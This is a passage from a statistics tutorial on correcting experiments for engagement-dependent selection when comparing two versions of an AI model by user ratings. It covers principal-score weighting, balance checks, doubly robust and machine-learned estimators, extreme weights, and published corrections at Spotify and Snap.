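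Feller and colleagues tried both methods on the Head Start Impact Study, which randomly offered children places in a US preschool programme. Their data covered 2,238 children with an offer and 1,348 without, with 20 covariates. About 13% of the children would have enrolled without an offer, 18% would not have enrolled even with one, and the middle group, 69%, would have enrolled only if offered a place. The two methods gave nearly identical results, as one would hope when the middle group is so large. The methods are more likely to disagree for a rating button, where the middle group is 3% of users and a small prediction error can be larger than the group itself.

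Neither method uses the outcome. Ding and Lu recommend settling the score model before looking at outcomes, so that analysts cannot keep adjusting it until they get the effect they want. A provider can do this by fitting the model to data on which users rated, with the ratings hidden.

### The balance check

Because the version has no effect on covariates in any principal stratum, an analyst can treat a covariate as if it were the outcome and see whether the method returns zero. For the always-engaged, the condition is

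$$E\!\left[\frac{p_0(X)/p_1(X)}{p_0/p_1}\,h(X)\;\Big|\;Z=1,S=1\right]=E\left[h(X)\mid Z=0,S=1\right],$$

where h(X) is any covariate or function of covariates. On the left, each new-version rater counts in proportion to the chance of being always-engaged. On the right is a plain average over old-version raters.

Suppose an analyst leaves subscriptions out of the score model and gives every new-version rater the same two-in-three chance of being a user who would always engage. Subscribers then make up 44.4% of the weighted new-version raters (400 of 900) but 50% of the old-version raters, a gap of about twice its standard error. With subscriptions in the model, the 400 subscribers count as 300 people and the 500 free users also count as 300, so subscribers make up 50% of both groups. When a covariate fails this balance check, Ding and Lu advise adding interactions or polynomial terms to the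 model until it passes.

Jiang, Yang and Ding (2020) derive further conditions in *Multiply robust estimation of causal effects under principal ignorability*. For example, the average over all users in the test, weighted by p<sub>0</sub>(x), should also match the average among old-version raters. It does here, because subscribers are 20% of users and have a score of 15%, compared with an average of 6%, so their weighted share is again 0.20 × 15% / 6% = 50%. If any of these conditions fails by more than chance would explain, that counts against the fitted model.

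In the Head Start data, Feller and colleagues found that every covariate's gap was below 0.1 standard deviations. The omitted subscription variable produces a gap of 0.11, so a provider using 0.1 as its limit would barely catch the mistake.

### Would a less flattering assistant satisfy monotonicity?

The assumption is most plausible when an intervention adds encouragement or removes an obstacle. Ding and Lu accept it for an experiment at an Indiana clinic that sent some doctors letters urging them to give flu shots, since such a letter is unlikely to make a patient refuse one. Jiang and colleagues accept it for the effect of growing up near a four-year college on whether people continue their education after high school. It is similarly plausible for a larger rating button, although even a reminder to rate might put off someone who would have rated without it.

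Comparing two versions of an assistant is like comparing two active drugs. In a prostate cancer trial, 50% of patients on one drug combination and 39% on the other survived a year, but Ding and Lu thought it unreasonable to assume that the better combination was better for every patient. Likewise, a less flattering model may lead users who click when delighted to stop responding and users who click when annoyed to start.

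Suppose that 600 of the 10,000 users in each arm rate a reply, but that only 300 people per 10,000 would rate both versions:

| Group | Users per 10,000 | Positive, old version | Positive, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-engaged | 300 | 180 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Engaged only under the old version | 300 | 270 (90%) | – |
| Engaged only under the new version | 300 | – | 60 (20%) |
| All who rate | 600 each | 450 (75%) | 240 (40%) |

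The positive share falls by 35 points, about 13 standard errors, although the always-engaged effect is zero. The engagement rates match exactly, so a test that compares them, such as the one the social media company Snap uses, would not detect the problem. Assuming monotonicity makes the problem worse, because equal rates then imply that the new-only group is empty and that all 600 raters in each arm are always-engaged. An analyst who made this assumption would report the whole 35-point fall as an effect on people who would rate either version.

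The data would be identical if the same 600 people per 10,000 rated both versions and their satisfaction fell from 75% to 40%. No number of ratings from this test can distinguish that serious loss of quality from a change only in who clicks.

### What the data can refute

Monotonicity implies p<sub>1</sub> ≥ p<sub>0</sub>, so a fall in overall engagement refutes it. It also implies p<sub>1</sub>(x) ≥ p<sub>0</sub>(x) for every kind of user, which is a more demanding test. Suppose the provider splits the users in the equal-rates example by what they mostly used the assistant for before the test:

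| | Users per arm | Rated the old version | Rated the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 5,000 | 400 (8%) | 250 (5%) |
| Programming | 5,000 | 200 (4%) | 350 (7%) |

Engagement among advice seekers falls by 3 points, about six standard errors, which means some of them would rate only the old version. There must be at least 150 such users per arm, and at least 150 programmers who would rate only the new version. So at most 450 users would always engage, not 600.

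The balance check would not detect this. If each advice seeker who rated the new version gets a weight of 8/5 and each programmer a weight of 4/7, the 250 and 350 raters count as 400 and 200, exactly as in the old arm. Jiang and colleagues note that the balance conditions hold whenever the models of engagement are correct, whether or not monotonicity is true. The weight of 8/5 does show that something is wrong, because it is supposed to be the probability that a rater is always-engaged, which cannot exceed one.

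A provider that searches hundreds of user groups will find some apparent falls in engagement by chance, so it should choose the groups in advance or confirm any fall on users it left out of the search. Finding no fall proves little, because if people who click from delight and people who click from annoyance have the same covariates, engagement can stay level in every group while half the raters change.

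Several experiments together can reveal more than a single experiment can. Jiang, Ding and Geng (2015), in *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials*, combined data from several colon cancer trials and concluded that monotonicity was untenable there. In its place they had to assume a form of homogeneity between the trials, which is also untestable but perhaps more plausible.

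### Working without monotonicity

Without monotonicity, the analyst needs another source for the missing equation. Ding and Lu assume a value for the ratio of the old-only group's size to the new-only group's. This works when engagement rates differ but fails in the equal-rates example. The two groups must then be the same size, so the ratio is 1 whether each contains 3 people or 300, and the formula for their size becomes zero divided by zero.

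A provider can avoid that problem by directly assuming the size of the old-only group. *Causal Vaccine Effects on Post-infection Outcomes in the Naturally Infected* (2026) takes the equivalent approach for vaccines, fixing the share of people whom a vaccine would cause to be infected. If a provider assumes that a share r of users would rate only the old version, the always-engaged share is p<sub>0</sub> − r. With r = 3%, this gives the correct 3% in the equal-rates example.

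Another option is to assume how strongly S(0) and S(1) go together. Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, use the odds ratio

$$\theta(x)=\frac{e_{\text{always}}(x)\,e_{\text{never}}(x)}{e_{\text{new only}}(x)\,e_{\text{old only}}(x)}.$$

This compares the odds of rating the new version between people who would rate the old one and people who would not. Once the analyst chooses θ, the two engagement rates determine all four group sizes. With 600 raters per 10,000 in each arm:

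| Assumed θ | Rate both versions | Rate only the old | Rate only the new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 36 | 564 | 564 |
| 10 | 188 | 412 | 412 |
| 30.3 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 100 | 407 | 193 | 193 |
| Infinite | 600 | 0 | 0 |

An infinite θ means monotonicity holds within each kind of user, but the direction can differ between kinds, so advice seekers could become less likely to rate and programmers more likely. At θ = 1, the two decisions are independent given the covariates. This value seems too low for a rating button, since some people rate things habitually and most never do. But a team that believes θ is well above 1 still has little reason to prefer 30 to 100, and choosing between them changes the estimated size of the always-engaged group by a third.

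The data cannot determine the association, so researchers commonly set it using subject knowledge and then vary it, according to *Partial identification of principal causal effects under violations of principal ignorability* (2024). The paper mainly considers intermediate variables that take many values, for which even monotonicity is too weak. For example, if engagement is measured in minutes of conversation instead of as a yes-or-no click, there are infinitely many principal strata, and monotonicity rules out some but still leaves infinitely many.

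When it is unclear whether monotonicity holds, it may be safer not to assume it. In *Semiparametric principal stratification analysis beyond monotonicity*, Tong, Kahan and colleagues (2025) developed estimators that don't require monotonicity and demonstrated them on a critical care trial where it was unlikely to hold. They found that wrongly assuming monotonicity often biased the results, while wrongly dropping it could leave them approximately valid.

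Under monotonicity, the raters in the old arm are all always-engaged, but without it, both arms mix always-engaged raters with others. In the equal-rates example, an analyst who knew that θ was 30.3 would know that half the raters in each arm are always-engaged, but not how those people voted. If the analyst then assumed that they voted like the other raters in their arm, the estimated effect would still be a fall of 35 points.

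## Weighting when selection is ignorable

Principal scores show how likely each rater is to be always-engaged, but not how satisfied the always-engaged are, so the provider also needs an assumption about outcomes to estimate an effect. *Response ignorability* is the assumption that raters are representative of similar users who got the same version and did not rate it. *Principal ignorability* is the assumption that, among the new version's raters with the same covariates, the always-engaged and the newly engaged are equally satisfied on average. The two assumptions lead to different weights and different targets, and in the running example one estimate is three times the other.

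Suppose the provider splits users by how often they used the assistant in the month before the test:

| | Frequent users | Occasional users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users per arm | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Rated the old version | 500 (10%) | 100 (2%) | 600 (6%) |
| Positive ratings of the old version | 400 (80%) | 50 (50%) | 450 (75%) |
| Rated the new version | 600 (12%) | 300 (6%) | 900 (9%) |
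| Positive ratings of the new version | 480 (80%) | 180 (60%) | 660 (73.3%) |

Neither type of user rated the new version lower. The overall share still fell by 1.7 points, because occasional users, who are harder to please, went from a sixth of raters to a third.

### Inverse probability weighting, for all users

An occasional user has a 2% chance of rating the old version, so each of the 100 who did can stand for 50 occasional users. *Inverse probability weighting* counts every observed outcome in this way, in proportion to one over its probability of being observed. Bia, Huber and Lafférs (2020), in *Double machine learning for sample selection models*, set out the conditions for problems such as measuring the effect of job training on wages, which exist only for people with jobs. In a randomised test, the main condition is response ignorability in both arms:

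$$Y(z)\perp S\mid Z=z,\,X\qquad\text{for } z=0 \text{ and } z=1.$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". For an average effect, it is enough that raters and non-raters with the same version and covariates have the same average Y(z). The response rate p<sub>z</sub>(x) must also be above zero for every kind of user in both arms, because weighting cannot represent a group that never rates.

The proof takes three steps. Write μ<sub>z</sub>(x) for the average outcome among raters of version z with covariates x, and set SY to zero for users who did not rate. Then

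$$\begin{aligned}
E\!\left[\frac{SY}{p_z(X)}\,\Big|\,Z=z,X\right]&=\frac{p_z(X)\,\mu_z(X)}{p_z(X)}=\mu_z(X)\\
&=E[Y(z)\mid Z=z,X]\\
&=E[Y(z)\mid X].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because a share p<sub>z</sub>(X) of users rate and their average satisfaction is μ<sub>z</sub>(X). Response ignorability gives the second line, and random assignment gives the third. Averaging over X gives E[Y(z)], the average satisfaction if everyone got version z.

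In the running example:

| | Positive ratings | Weight | Estimated satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, frequent | 400 | 1/0.10 = 10 | 4,000 |
| Old version, occasional | 50 | 1/0.02 = 50 | 2,500 |
| New version, frequent | 480 | 1/0.12 = 8.33 | 4,000 |
| New version, occasional | 180 | 1/0.06 = 16.67 | 3,000 |

The old version satisfies an estimated 6,500 of 10,000 users and the new version 7,000, so the effect for everyone is +5 points.

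This estimate depends heavily on the assumption because it uses 600 raters to infer the views of 9,400 people who got the old version and did not rate it. Bia and colleagues also require that the outcome itself does not affect selection, which fails if people rate because they are pleased or annoyed.

Weighting can use some facts recorded after assignment. Suppose users whose code crashes are less satisfied and more likely to rate, and let M be whether a user's code crashed, which the logs record. The analyst can weight each rating by one over P(S = 1 | Z, X, M), provided that response is ignorable once M is known. But the version affects who has a crash, so comparing the versions only among users whose code crashed would repeat the mistake of post-treatment selection. The weights avoid this by restoring each arm's own mix of crashes and successes.

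### Principal-score weighting, for the always-engaged

Under monotonicity, the old version's raters already represent the always-engaged, so only the new version's raters need weights. Principal ignorability, in the form this target requires, is

$$E[Y(1)\mid U=\text{always},X]=E[Y(1)\mid U=\text{new only},X].$$

Among frequent users, for example, the condition requires that people who would leave a rating with either version and people who would leave one only with the new version be equally satisfied with the new version on average. It does not restrict the satisfaction of people who would not leave a rating with either version, or anyone's satisfaction with the old version.

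Ding and Lu proved that the always-engaged effect is then

$$E[w(X)\,Y\mid Z=1,S=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0,S=1],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_0(x)/p_1(x)}{p_0/p_1}.$$

To see why, let f(x) be the share of all users with covariates x. Among the always-engaged that share is f(x)p<sub>0</sub>(x)/p<sub>0</sub>, and among raters of the new version it is f(x)p<sub>1</sub>(x)/p<sub>1</sub>. Dividing one by the other gives w(x), so the weights turn the covariate mix of the new version's raters into that of the always-engaged:

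$$\begin{aligned}
E[w(X)\,Y\mid Z=1,S=1]&=E[w(X)\,\mu_1(X)\mid Z=1,S=1]\\
&=E[\mu_1(X)\mid U=\text{always}]\\
&=E[Y(1)\mid U=\text{always}].
\end{aligned}$$

The last line uses principal ignorability. The raters with covariates x fall into two groups, and if both groups have the same average, that is also the average over all these raters, μ<sub>1</sub>(x).

In practice, the analyst weights each rater by p<sub>0</sub>(x)/p<sub>1</sub>(x) and divides by the sum of the weights:

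| New version | Weight | Raters after weighting | Positive ratings after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10/12 = 0.833 | 600 × 0.833 = 500 | 480 × 0.833 = 400 |
| Occasional | 2/6 = 0.333 | 300 × 0.333 = 100 | 180 × 0.333 = 60 |
| Total | | 600 | 460 (76.7%) |

The always-engaged effect is 76.7% − 75% = +1.7 points. It differs from the +5 for everyone only because the two groups have different shares of occasional users. Under both assumptions, the new version adds 10 points among occasional users and has no effect on frequent ones. Occasional users are a sixth of the always-engaged, which gives an effect of 10/6 ≈ 1.7 points, and half of all users, which gives 10/2 = 5.

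For an intervention that can only reduce engagement, such as the rule that cuts conversations off, the arms swap roles, so the old version's conversations get the weights, p<sub>1</sub>(x)/p<sub>0</sub>(x), and the principal ignorability assumption concerns Y(0). *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes* (2026), a tutorial for medical trials, also stresses that the form of principal ignorability depends on the form of monotonicity. Without monotonicity, the analyst must weight both arms and make an assumption about each potential outcome.

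The two kinds of weighting can be combined under the cut-off rule. Inverse weighting cannot recover the quality of a tenth reply that the assistant never wrote, so only the always-engaged effect is available. But if some tenth replies were written and not rated, Ding and Lu suggest dividing each principal-score weight by the probability of a rating given assignment, engagement and covariates. Principal scores then account for conversations that ended early, and inverse probabilities account for users who stayed but did not rate the reply.

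Principal ignorability is a strong assumption, but it is attractive partly because the alternatives can be so unstable. In the prostate cancer trial that Ding and Lu reanalysed, weighting estimated the effect on always-survivors' quality of life at 3.1 points, with a standard error of 3.0. A model that instead assumed normally distributed outcomes within each group estimated it at 12.3, with a standard error of 47.2. But in Ding and Lu's simulations, the weighting estimates became biased when the analysis left out a covariate that strongly predicted group membership and also affected the outcome. The choice of covariates therefore matters more than the choice of weighting formula.

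### Why neither assumption implies the other

Response ignorability is an assumption about how raters compare with non-raters of the same version, while principal ignorability is about how two kinds of rater compare. Either can hold when the other fails, as these two possibilities for occasional users show. The middle columns give satisfaction with the new version. Ratings of the old version are ignorable in both rows.

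| What holds | Always-engaged (2%) | New only (4%) | Never-engaged (94%) | True always-engaged effect | True effect for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response ignorability only | 70% | 55% | 60% | +3.3 | +5.0 |
| Principal ignorability only | 60% | 60% | 40% | +1.7 | −4.4 |

Raters of the new version average 60% in both rows, so the logs are identical and the estimates are again +1.7 and +5. In the top row, +5 is right but +1.7 is too low, because habitual raters like the new version more than the newly engaged do. In the bottom row, +1.7 is right but +5 is wrong, because the never-engaged, whose views the ratings miss, are unhappy enough that the new version makes users worse off overall.

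As Jiang and colleagues explain, an assumption like response ignorability rules out a link between Y(1) and S(1), given covariates. Principal ignorability allows that link but rules out one between Y(1) and S(0) among people with the same S(1). Ding and Lu first state a stronger condition, that each potential outcome is independent of U given X, which would imply both assumptions. They adopt it because it is easier to interpret, but show that equal averages are sufficient. *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (2025) also relies on equal averages, and calls this a significantly less stringent condition.

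For a rating button, principal ignorability is probably the easier assumption to defend, since everyone being compared is willing to click on the new version. But the provider learns about only 6% of its users.

### Combining two models so that one can be wrong

The provider can count everything directly when there are two types of user, but with dozens of covariates it needs models, any of which may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues model the probability of getting the new version, the principal score, and the average outcome among observed users. They derive one formula for the always-engaged effect from each pair of models, then an estimator that combines all three. This estimator converges on the right answer if any two of the models are correct.

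In a randomised test the assignment probability is known, so either the principal-score model or the outcome model may be wrong. A simplified form of the estimator for the new version is

$$\underbrace{\text{average of }\mu_1(X)}_{\text{raters of the old version}}\;+\;\underbrace{\text{weighted average of }Y-\mu_1(X)}_{\text{raters of the new version}},$$

with the same weights as before, p<sub>0</sub>(x)/p<sub>1</sub>(x). The first term predicts how satisfied the always-engaged would be with the new version, and the second corrects the prediction using its errors on people who rated that version.

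Suppose the outcome model ignores user type and predicts 73.3% for everyone. This prediction is 6.7 points too low for frequent users and 13.3 points too high for occasional ones. After weighting, there are 500 frequent and 100 occasional raters, so the average correction is (500 × 6.7 − 100 × 13.3)/600 = 3.3 points, which restores the correct 76.7%. Now suppose the outcome model is right but the score model ignores user type. The outcome model's errors average zero within each type, so the correction is zero even with the wrong weights, and the first term is already 76.7%.

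| Score model includes user type | Outcome model includes user type | Estimated always-engaged effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +1.7 |
| Yes | No | +1.7 |
| No | Yes | +1.7 |
| No | No | −1.7 |

The full estimator also uses the covariates of people who did not rate. If all the statistical models are right, it is at least as precise in large samples as any other well-behaved estimator. Ding and Lu's earlier weighting estimator lacks both properties. Jiang and colleagues recommend the full estimator even for randomised experiments.

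Bia and colleagues give the matching estimator for all users. It averages the following over everyone in the test:

$$\mu_z(X)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{Z=z\}\,S\,\{Y-\mu_z(X)\}}{P(Z=z)\,p_z(X)}.$$

The term **1**{Z = z} is 1 for users who got version z and 0 for the rest. In a randomised test, the estimator converges to E[Y(z)] if either the outcome model or the response model is correct.

"Robust" can mislead here because it refers only to errors in the models. If frequent habitual raters and frequent newly engaged raters differ in satisfaction, the always-engaged estimate will be wrong even if both models fit the data perfectly.

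### Machine-learned models

A provider with hundreds of covariates may prefer to fit the models with random forests or neural networks. These methods shrink or smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, which introduces bias. Using the predictions directly in a weighting formula would bias the estimated effect too. *Debiased machine learning* uses combined formulas like the ones above, in which the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. If the response model is wrong by 10% and the outcome model by 5 points for every kind of user, the estimated average is wrong by about half a point.

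The errors have to shrink fast enough as data accumulate. A sufficient rate for each model is n<sup>−1/4</sup>, where n is the number of users. At n = 10,000 this is 0.1, and the product of two such errors is 0.01, or n<sup>−1/2</sup>, which is the scale of ordinary sampling error. The method also keeps a user's own data out of the model that makes predictions for that user. Bia and colleagues do this by *cross-fitting*:

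1. Divide the users into several parts, for example five.
2. For each part, fit the models for assignment, response and outcome on the other four.
3. Use those models to compute the expression above for every user in the part left out.
4. Average the results over all users.

They applied it to women in Job Corps, a large US training programme for disadvantaged young people, and found some evidence that training raised hourly wages in the longer run. Jiang and colleagues prove a similar large-sample result for effects within principal strata.

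A theorem about large samples may offer little reassurance when few people respond. Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, simulated data in which the true effect was 1 and selection was ignorable given the covariates. They compared a method that ignores selection, the estimator of Bia and colleagues fitted with random forests, and their own, which learns the weights directly. It does so by searching for weights that satisfy a balancing equation instead of estimating small probabilities and dividing by them. The average estimates over 200 simulations were:

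| People in the sample | Ignoring selection | Dividing by estimated probabilities | Learning the weights directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 4,000 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 16,000 | 0.70 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

Both corrections help, but the reported standard errors understate the error in the estimates. With 16,000 people, dividing by estimated probabilities gave estimates that were 0.06 too high on average. That is more than five times the standard error of 0.011, so a typical 95% confidence interval would have missed the true value. The simulated relationships were linear, so the bias fell, as expected, when the researchers replaced the forests with the lasso, a form of linear regression.

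The same thing may have happened in the real-data example, which estimates the gap in log weekly wages between men and women in a US survey where some workers did not report their pay. Among college graduates, the estimate was −0.153 (standard error 0.001) from dividing by probabilities and −0.128 (standard error 0.002) from learned weights. The two methods make the same ignorability assumption and use the same 297,178 people, so most of the disagreement must come from how they fit the models. A provider would do well to run more than one learner and report the spread of estimates. In the running example, any model of occasional users' satisfaction with the old version would have just 100 ratings to learn from.

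### Extreme weights and effective sample size

If one of the old version's 100 occasional raters changes a thumbs down to a thumbs up, the estimate for all users moves by half a percentage point, because that rater represents 50 of the 10,000 users. Finer categories make this worse. If only one person rated in a group of 1,000 users, that rating would determine the estimate for a tenth of all users. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* (2026) warns that a few such observations can dominate an estimate, and that estimators which add an outcome model can also deteriorate sharply.

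Principal-score weights are safer in this respect. Before normalisation, the weight p<sub>0</sub>(x)/p<sub>1</sub>(x) is a probability, so it cannot exceed one, and a rater of the new version never counts as more than one person, however rare ratings are among similar users. Ding and Lu present this as an advantage over inverse weights, which have no upper limit.

Survey statisticians measure the precision lost to unequal weights with a formula due to Leslie Kish, which *weightflow* (2026) builds into software for survey weighting:

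$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

This *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision. For the old version, inverse weighting gives 500 raters a weight of 10 and 100 raters a weight of 50. The weights sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to 300,000, so the effective sample size is 10,000²/300,000 ≈ 333. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) proves that the effective sample size of an inverse-weighted analysis cannot exceed the number of respondents, however many people the weights represent. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) defines it separately for each arm, which is useful here because the two arms have very different weights.

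| Comparison | Estimate (points) | Effective raters, old version | Effective raters, new version | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −1.7 | 600 | 900 | 2.3 |
| Always-engaged | +1.7 | 600 | 800 | 2.2 |
| All users | +5.0 | 333 | 800 | 3.1 |

With 10,000 users per arm, chance alone could explain any of the three estimates. If each arm had a million users and the percentages stayed the same, the same ratings would show a clear decline in the raw comparison but clear improvements in both weighted comparisons.

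The R-indicator, another diagnostic in *weightflow*, equals one minus twice the standard deviation of the response probabilities. Values near one suggest that respondents are representative. For the old version it is 1 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.92, even though frequent users are five times as likely to rate as occasional ones. When hardly anyone responds, the probabilities are all small, so their standard deviation is small too. The R-indicator is therefore a poor way to judge whether the users who press rating buttons are representative.

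Analysts often limit extreme weights by raising the smallest probabilities to a fixed floor. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) uses a floor of 0.025 for the probability of treatment, which caps each weight at 40. The smallest estimated probability in its data on 1,566 people was 0.044, so the floor changed nothing. In the running example, the same floor on response rates would give the old version's occasional raters a weight of 40 instead of 50. The old version's estimated satisfaction would rise from 65% to (4,000 + 2,000)/(5,000 + 4,000) = 66.7%, and the effect for everyone would fall from +5 to +3.3 points. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) describes how limiting weights reduces variance but introduces bias, and notes that standard confidence intervals may be invalid when some weights are very large. A provider that uses a floor should report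 how many ratings it affects and what the estimate would be without it.

That calculation divided the weighted total by the sum of the weights, 9,000. If the analyst had divided by the 10,000 users instead, the old version would have scored 60% and the estimated effect would have doubled to +10. Jiang and colleagues had the same problem with data on 3,010 American men, when they estimated how growing up near a college affected the wages of those who continued their education only because they grew up near one. Without normalisation, the estimated effect on log wages was −0.87. With it, the estimate was +0.15, close to their other estimates. They attribute the discrepancy to extreme fitted probabilities. Log wages in these data range from 4.6 to 7.8, so for an average log wage of 6, weights that sum to 10% too much would be enough to shift the average by 0.6.

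### Standard errors when users rate several times

The standard errors above assume one rating per user. Someone who rates three replies does not provide three independent pieces of evidence, because a person who is easy to please tends to be pleased each time. If every rater gives m ratings and any two ratings by the same person have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

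times what it would be with independent ratings. With three ratings each and a correlation of 0.5, the variance doubles. An analyst who treated the ratings as independent would report standard errors too small by a factor of 1.4, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the truth only about 83% of the time.

The *bootstrap* can account for this if the analyst resamples users. It draws many samples with replacement, each the size of the original, repeats the whole calculation on each, and uses the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. Jiang and colleagues use it with one record per person. With repeated ratings, each draw should pick users and keep all of a user's ratings together. The analyst should also refit the response and outcome models in each draw, since their errors are part of the uncertainty. Cross-fitting should likewise keep each user's ratings in one part of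 the data. Otherwise, the models will make predictions for users whose other ratings were used to fit them.

Resampling users corrects the standard error, but users who rate often still have more influence on the pooled average. If the new version prompts some users to rate more replies, their share of that average also grows. Averaging each user's ratings first gives every rater one outcome, to which the weights can then be applied. Even then, weights based on which users respond cannot correct for which replies those users choose to rate. A user may, for example, rate only the best replies under one version and only the worst under the other.

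## Experiments on deployed products that corrected for engagement

Few companies publish how they correct their results when a product change alters which users engage. Spotify and Snap have published their corrections in enough detail for outsiders to check, and a university study of AI-written feedback used a related method.

### Podcast recommendations at Spotify

In April 2019, Spotify tested whether machine-learned recommendations would get more people to try podcasts. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes the two-week trial of 852,937 paying users in seventeen countries, none of whom had played or followed a podcast on Spotify before. Every user saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. In the treatment arm, a neural network chose the podcasts based on the user's music listening and demographic details. Users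 in the control arm saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

Personalisation raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%. It raised the number of users who streamed any podcast by even more, 36.33%, so streams per listener fell by about 5%. Either individual listeners played less, or the new listeners were lighter users than the rest. To separate the two, Holtz and colleagues used Ding and Lu's principal scores, with S = 1 for anyone who streamed at least one podcast during the trial:

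| Group | Effect on streams per person | 95% interval | Approximate share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stream from either shelf | −0.082 | −0.112 to −0.055 | 4.8% |
| Would stream only from the personalised shelf | +1.505 | 1.488 to 1.522 | 1.7% |

The shares in the last column follow from the published averages. Under monotonicity, the second group is 36.33% as large as the first, and the two groups' effects must add up to the overall gain of about 0.022 streams per user. Per 10,000 users, new listeners added about 260 streams and always-engaged users played about 40 fewer.

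The gain among new listeners was bound to be positive, because people who would stream nothing from the control shelf cannot stream less. The small loss among the always-engaged is more informative, because it suggests that personalisation did not make existing listeners play more.

The trial also measured the variety of people's listening by its *Shannon entropy*, which is zero if all of a person's streams fall in one category and 0.69 if they divide evenly between two. The result depends on who is in the average:

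| Average over | Change in entropy |
|---|---|
| All users, counting non-listeners as zero | up 21.16% |
| Users who streamed a podcast | down 11.51% |
| Always-engaged users | down 0.070, from a control-arm average of about 0.62 among listeners |

The figure in the first row rises because more people listened to at least one podcast. It is weak evidence about variety, since a person who plays no podcasts has no mix of podcasts to measure. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that the second row isn't a causal effect, and use the third to argue that personalisation narrowed what individuals listened to.

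The correction barely changed the estimate. The raw gap among listeners was 0.071, compared with 0.070 for the always-engaged. Selection may have been mild, or the principal scores may have been too weak to correct for it. The models that produced the scores used only age group, gender and account age, which together with the treatment explained just 0.3% of the variation in streams between users. If covariates barely predict who will listen, every treated listener gets nearly the same weight, and the weighted comparison gives nearly the same result as the raw one.

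The researchers ran Ding and Lu's balance check and found almost no difference between the arms within each group, but they checked only the three covariates already in the model. Spotify also had everyone's music history, which the recommender relied on. People with narrow musical tastes might be easier to win over with personalised suggestions, and might also choose a narrow range of podcasts. Principal ignorability would then fail, but the check would still pass. Testing balance on past music listening would have been more informative.

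Monotonicity is also doubtful here, because the personalised shelf replaced the popular shows instead of adding to them. Someone who would have played a popular show might have found nothing appealing on the personalised shelf. Holtz and colleagues fitted a separate regression in each arm. Where a user's always-engaged and never-engaged probabilities added to more than one, they set the remaining probability to zero and rescaled the other two. This keeps the probabilities valid but discards evidence against monotonicity. The joint EM fit gave similar results, but it also assumes monotonicity.

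A smaller worry is that the trial's arms may have contained different kinds of users before anyone chose a podcast. Spotify randomised groups of users, and the treatment groups contained about 1% fewer exposed users on average. The researchers attribute the shortfall to random errors in generating recommendations. The arms would have differed if those errors were more common for people with little listening history.

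### App speed at Snap

Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, measures how long the app takes to open and how quickly the camera starts. A user who never opens the camera has no camera delay to record. Xie, Xu and colleagues (*How to Measure Your App*, 2021) became suspicious when a notification change unrelated to the app's speed seemed to alter many of these measurements. The change had affected how many people opened the app, and therefore whose phones supplied the data.

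Their *self-selection sample ratio test* compares the share of users in each arm who have a value for the metric. If those shares are p̂<sub>1</sub> and p̂<sub>0</sub>, the arms contain n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>0</sub> users, and p̂ is the share in both arms combined, the usual test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\hat p_1-\hat p_0}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(1/n_1+1/n_0\right)}}.$$

Xie and colleagues recommend an alert when the p-value is below 0.001. They applied the test to 11 metrics in 61 experiments that had changed how many days people used Snapchat. In more than 20% of those experiments, most of the metrics failed the test. The rate across all of Snap's experiments may be lower, since these were chosen for their effect on activity.

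The test measures confidence that engagement changed, not how much the change distorts the outcome. With 10 million users per arm, a gap between 89.32% and 89.39% is about five standard errors. With 10,000 users per arm, it would be less than a fifth of a standard error.

When a metric fails, Snap applies two corrections. Both divide users into groups by device model and by whether their activity in the week before the test was above or below average. *Imputation* fills each missing value with one drawn at random from users in the same group and the same arm. *Matching* drops users with missing values and reweights the remaining control users to match the remaining treated users' mix of devices and past activity.

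Both corrections assume response ignorability, but they estimate effects for different people. With frequent and occasional users as the two kinds, the rating example from the last section gives:

| Method | Whose satisfaction it estimates | Effect of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Principal-score weighting | Users who would rate either version | +1.7 points |
| Snap's matching | Users who would rate the new version | +3.3 points |
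| Snap's imputation | All users in the test | +5.0 points |

For matching, each frequent user who rated the old version gets a weight of 600/500 = 1.2, and each occasional user who rated it gets 300/100 = 3. The old version's weighted score is (480 + 150)/900 = 70%, compared with 73.3% for the new one. The estimate falls between the other two because occasional users, the only ones who prefer the new version, make up a third of these raters.

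If a change can only reduce engagement, matching is the same as principal-score weighting. If a change increases engagement, matching includes people who would have had no recorded value without the change. Including them is reasonable when the outcome is satisfaction, which can exist without being recorded, but not when it is camera speed, which doesn't exist for someone who would never have opened the camera.

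Imputation can also understate uncertainty when few people respond. In the rating example, imputing the missing values turns 600 old-version ratings and 900 new-version ratings into 10,000 apparent ratings per arm. An ordinary t-test on the completed data would give a standard error of about 0.7 points, when it should be about 3.1. The 5-point effect would look highly significant, although chance could explain it. The problem is milder in the Snap experiments below, where between 54% and 89% of users had an observed value.

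Xie and colleagues tested both corrections on experiments that should not have affected the metric in question, so any significant difference was probably false:

| What changed | Treated users with a value | Control users with a value | Raw difference | After imputation | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
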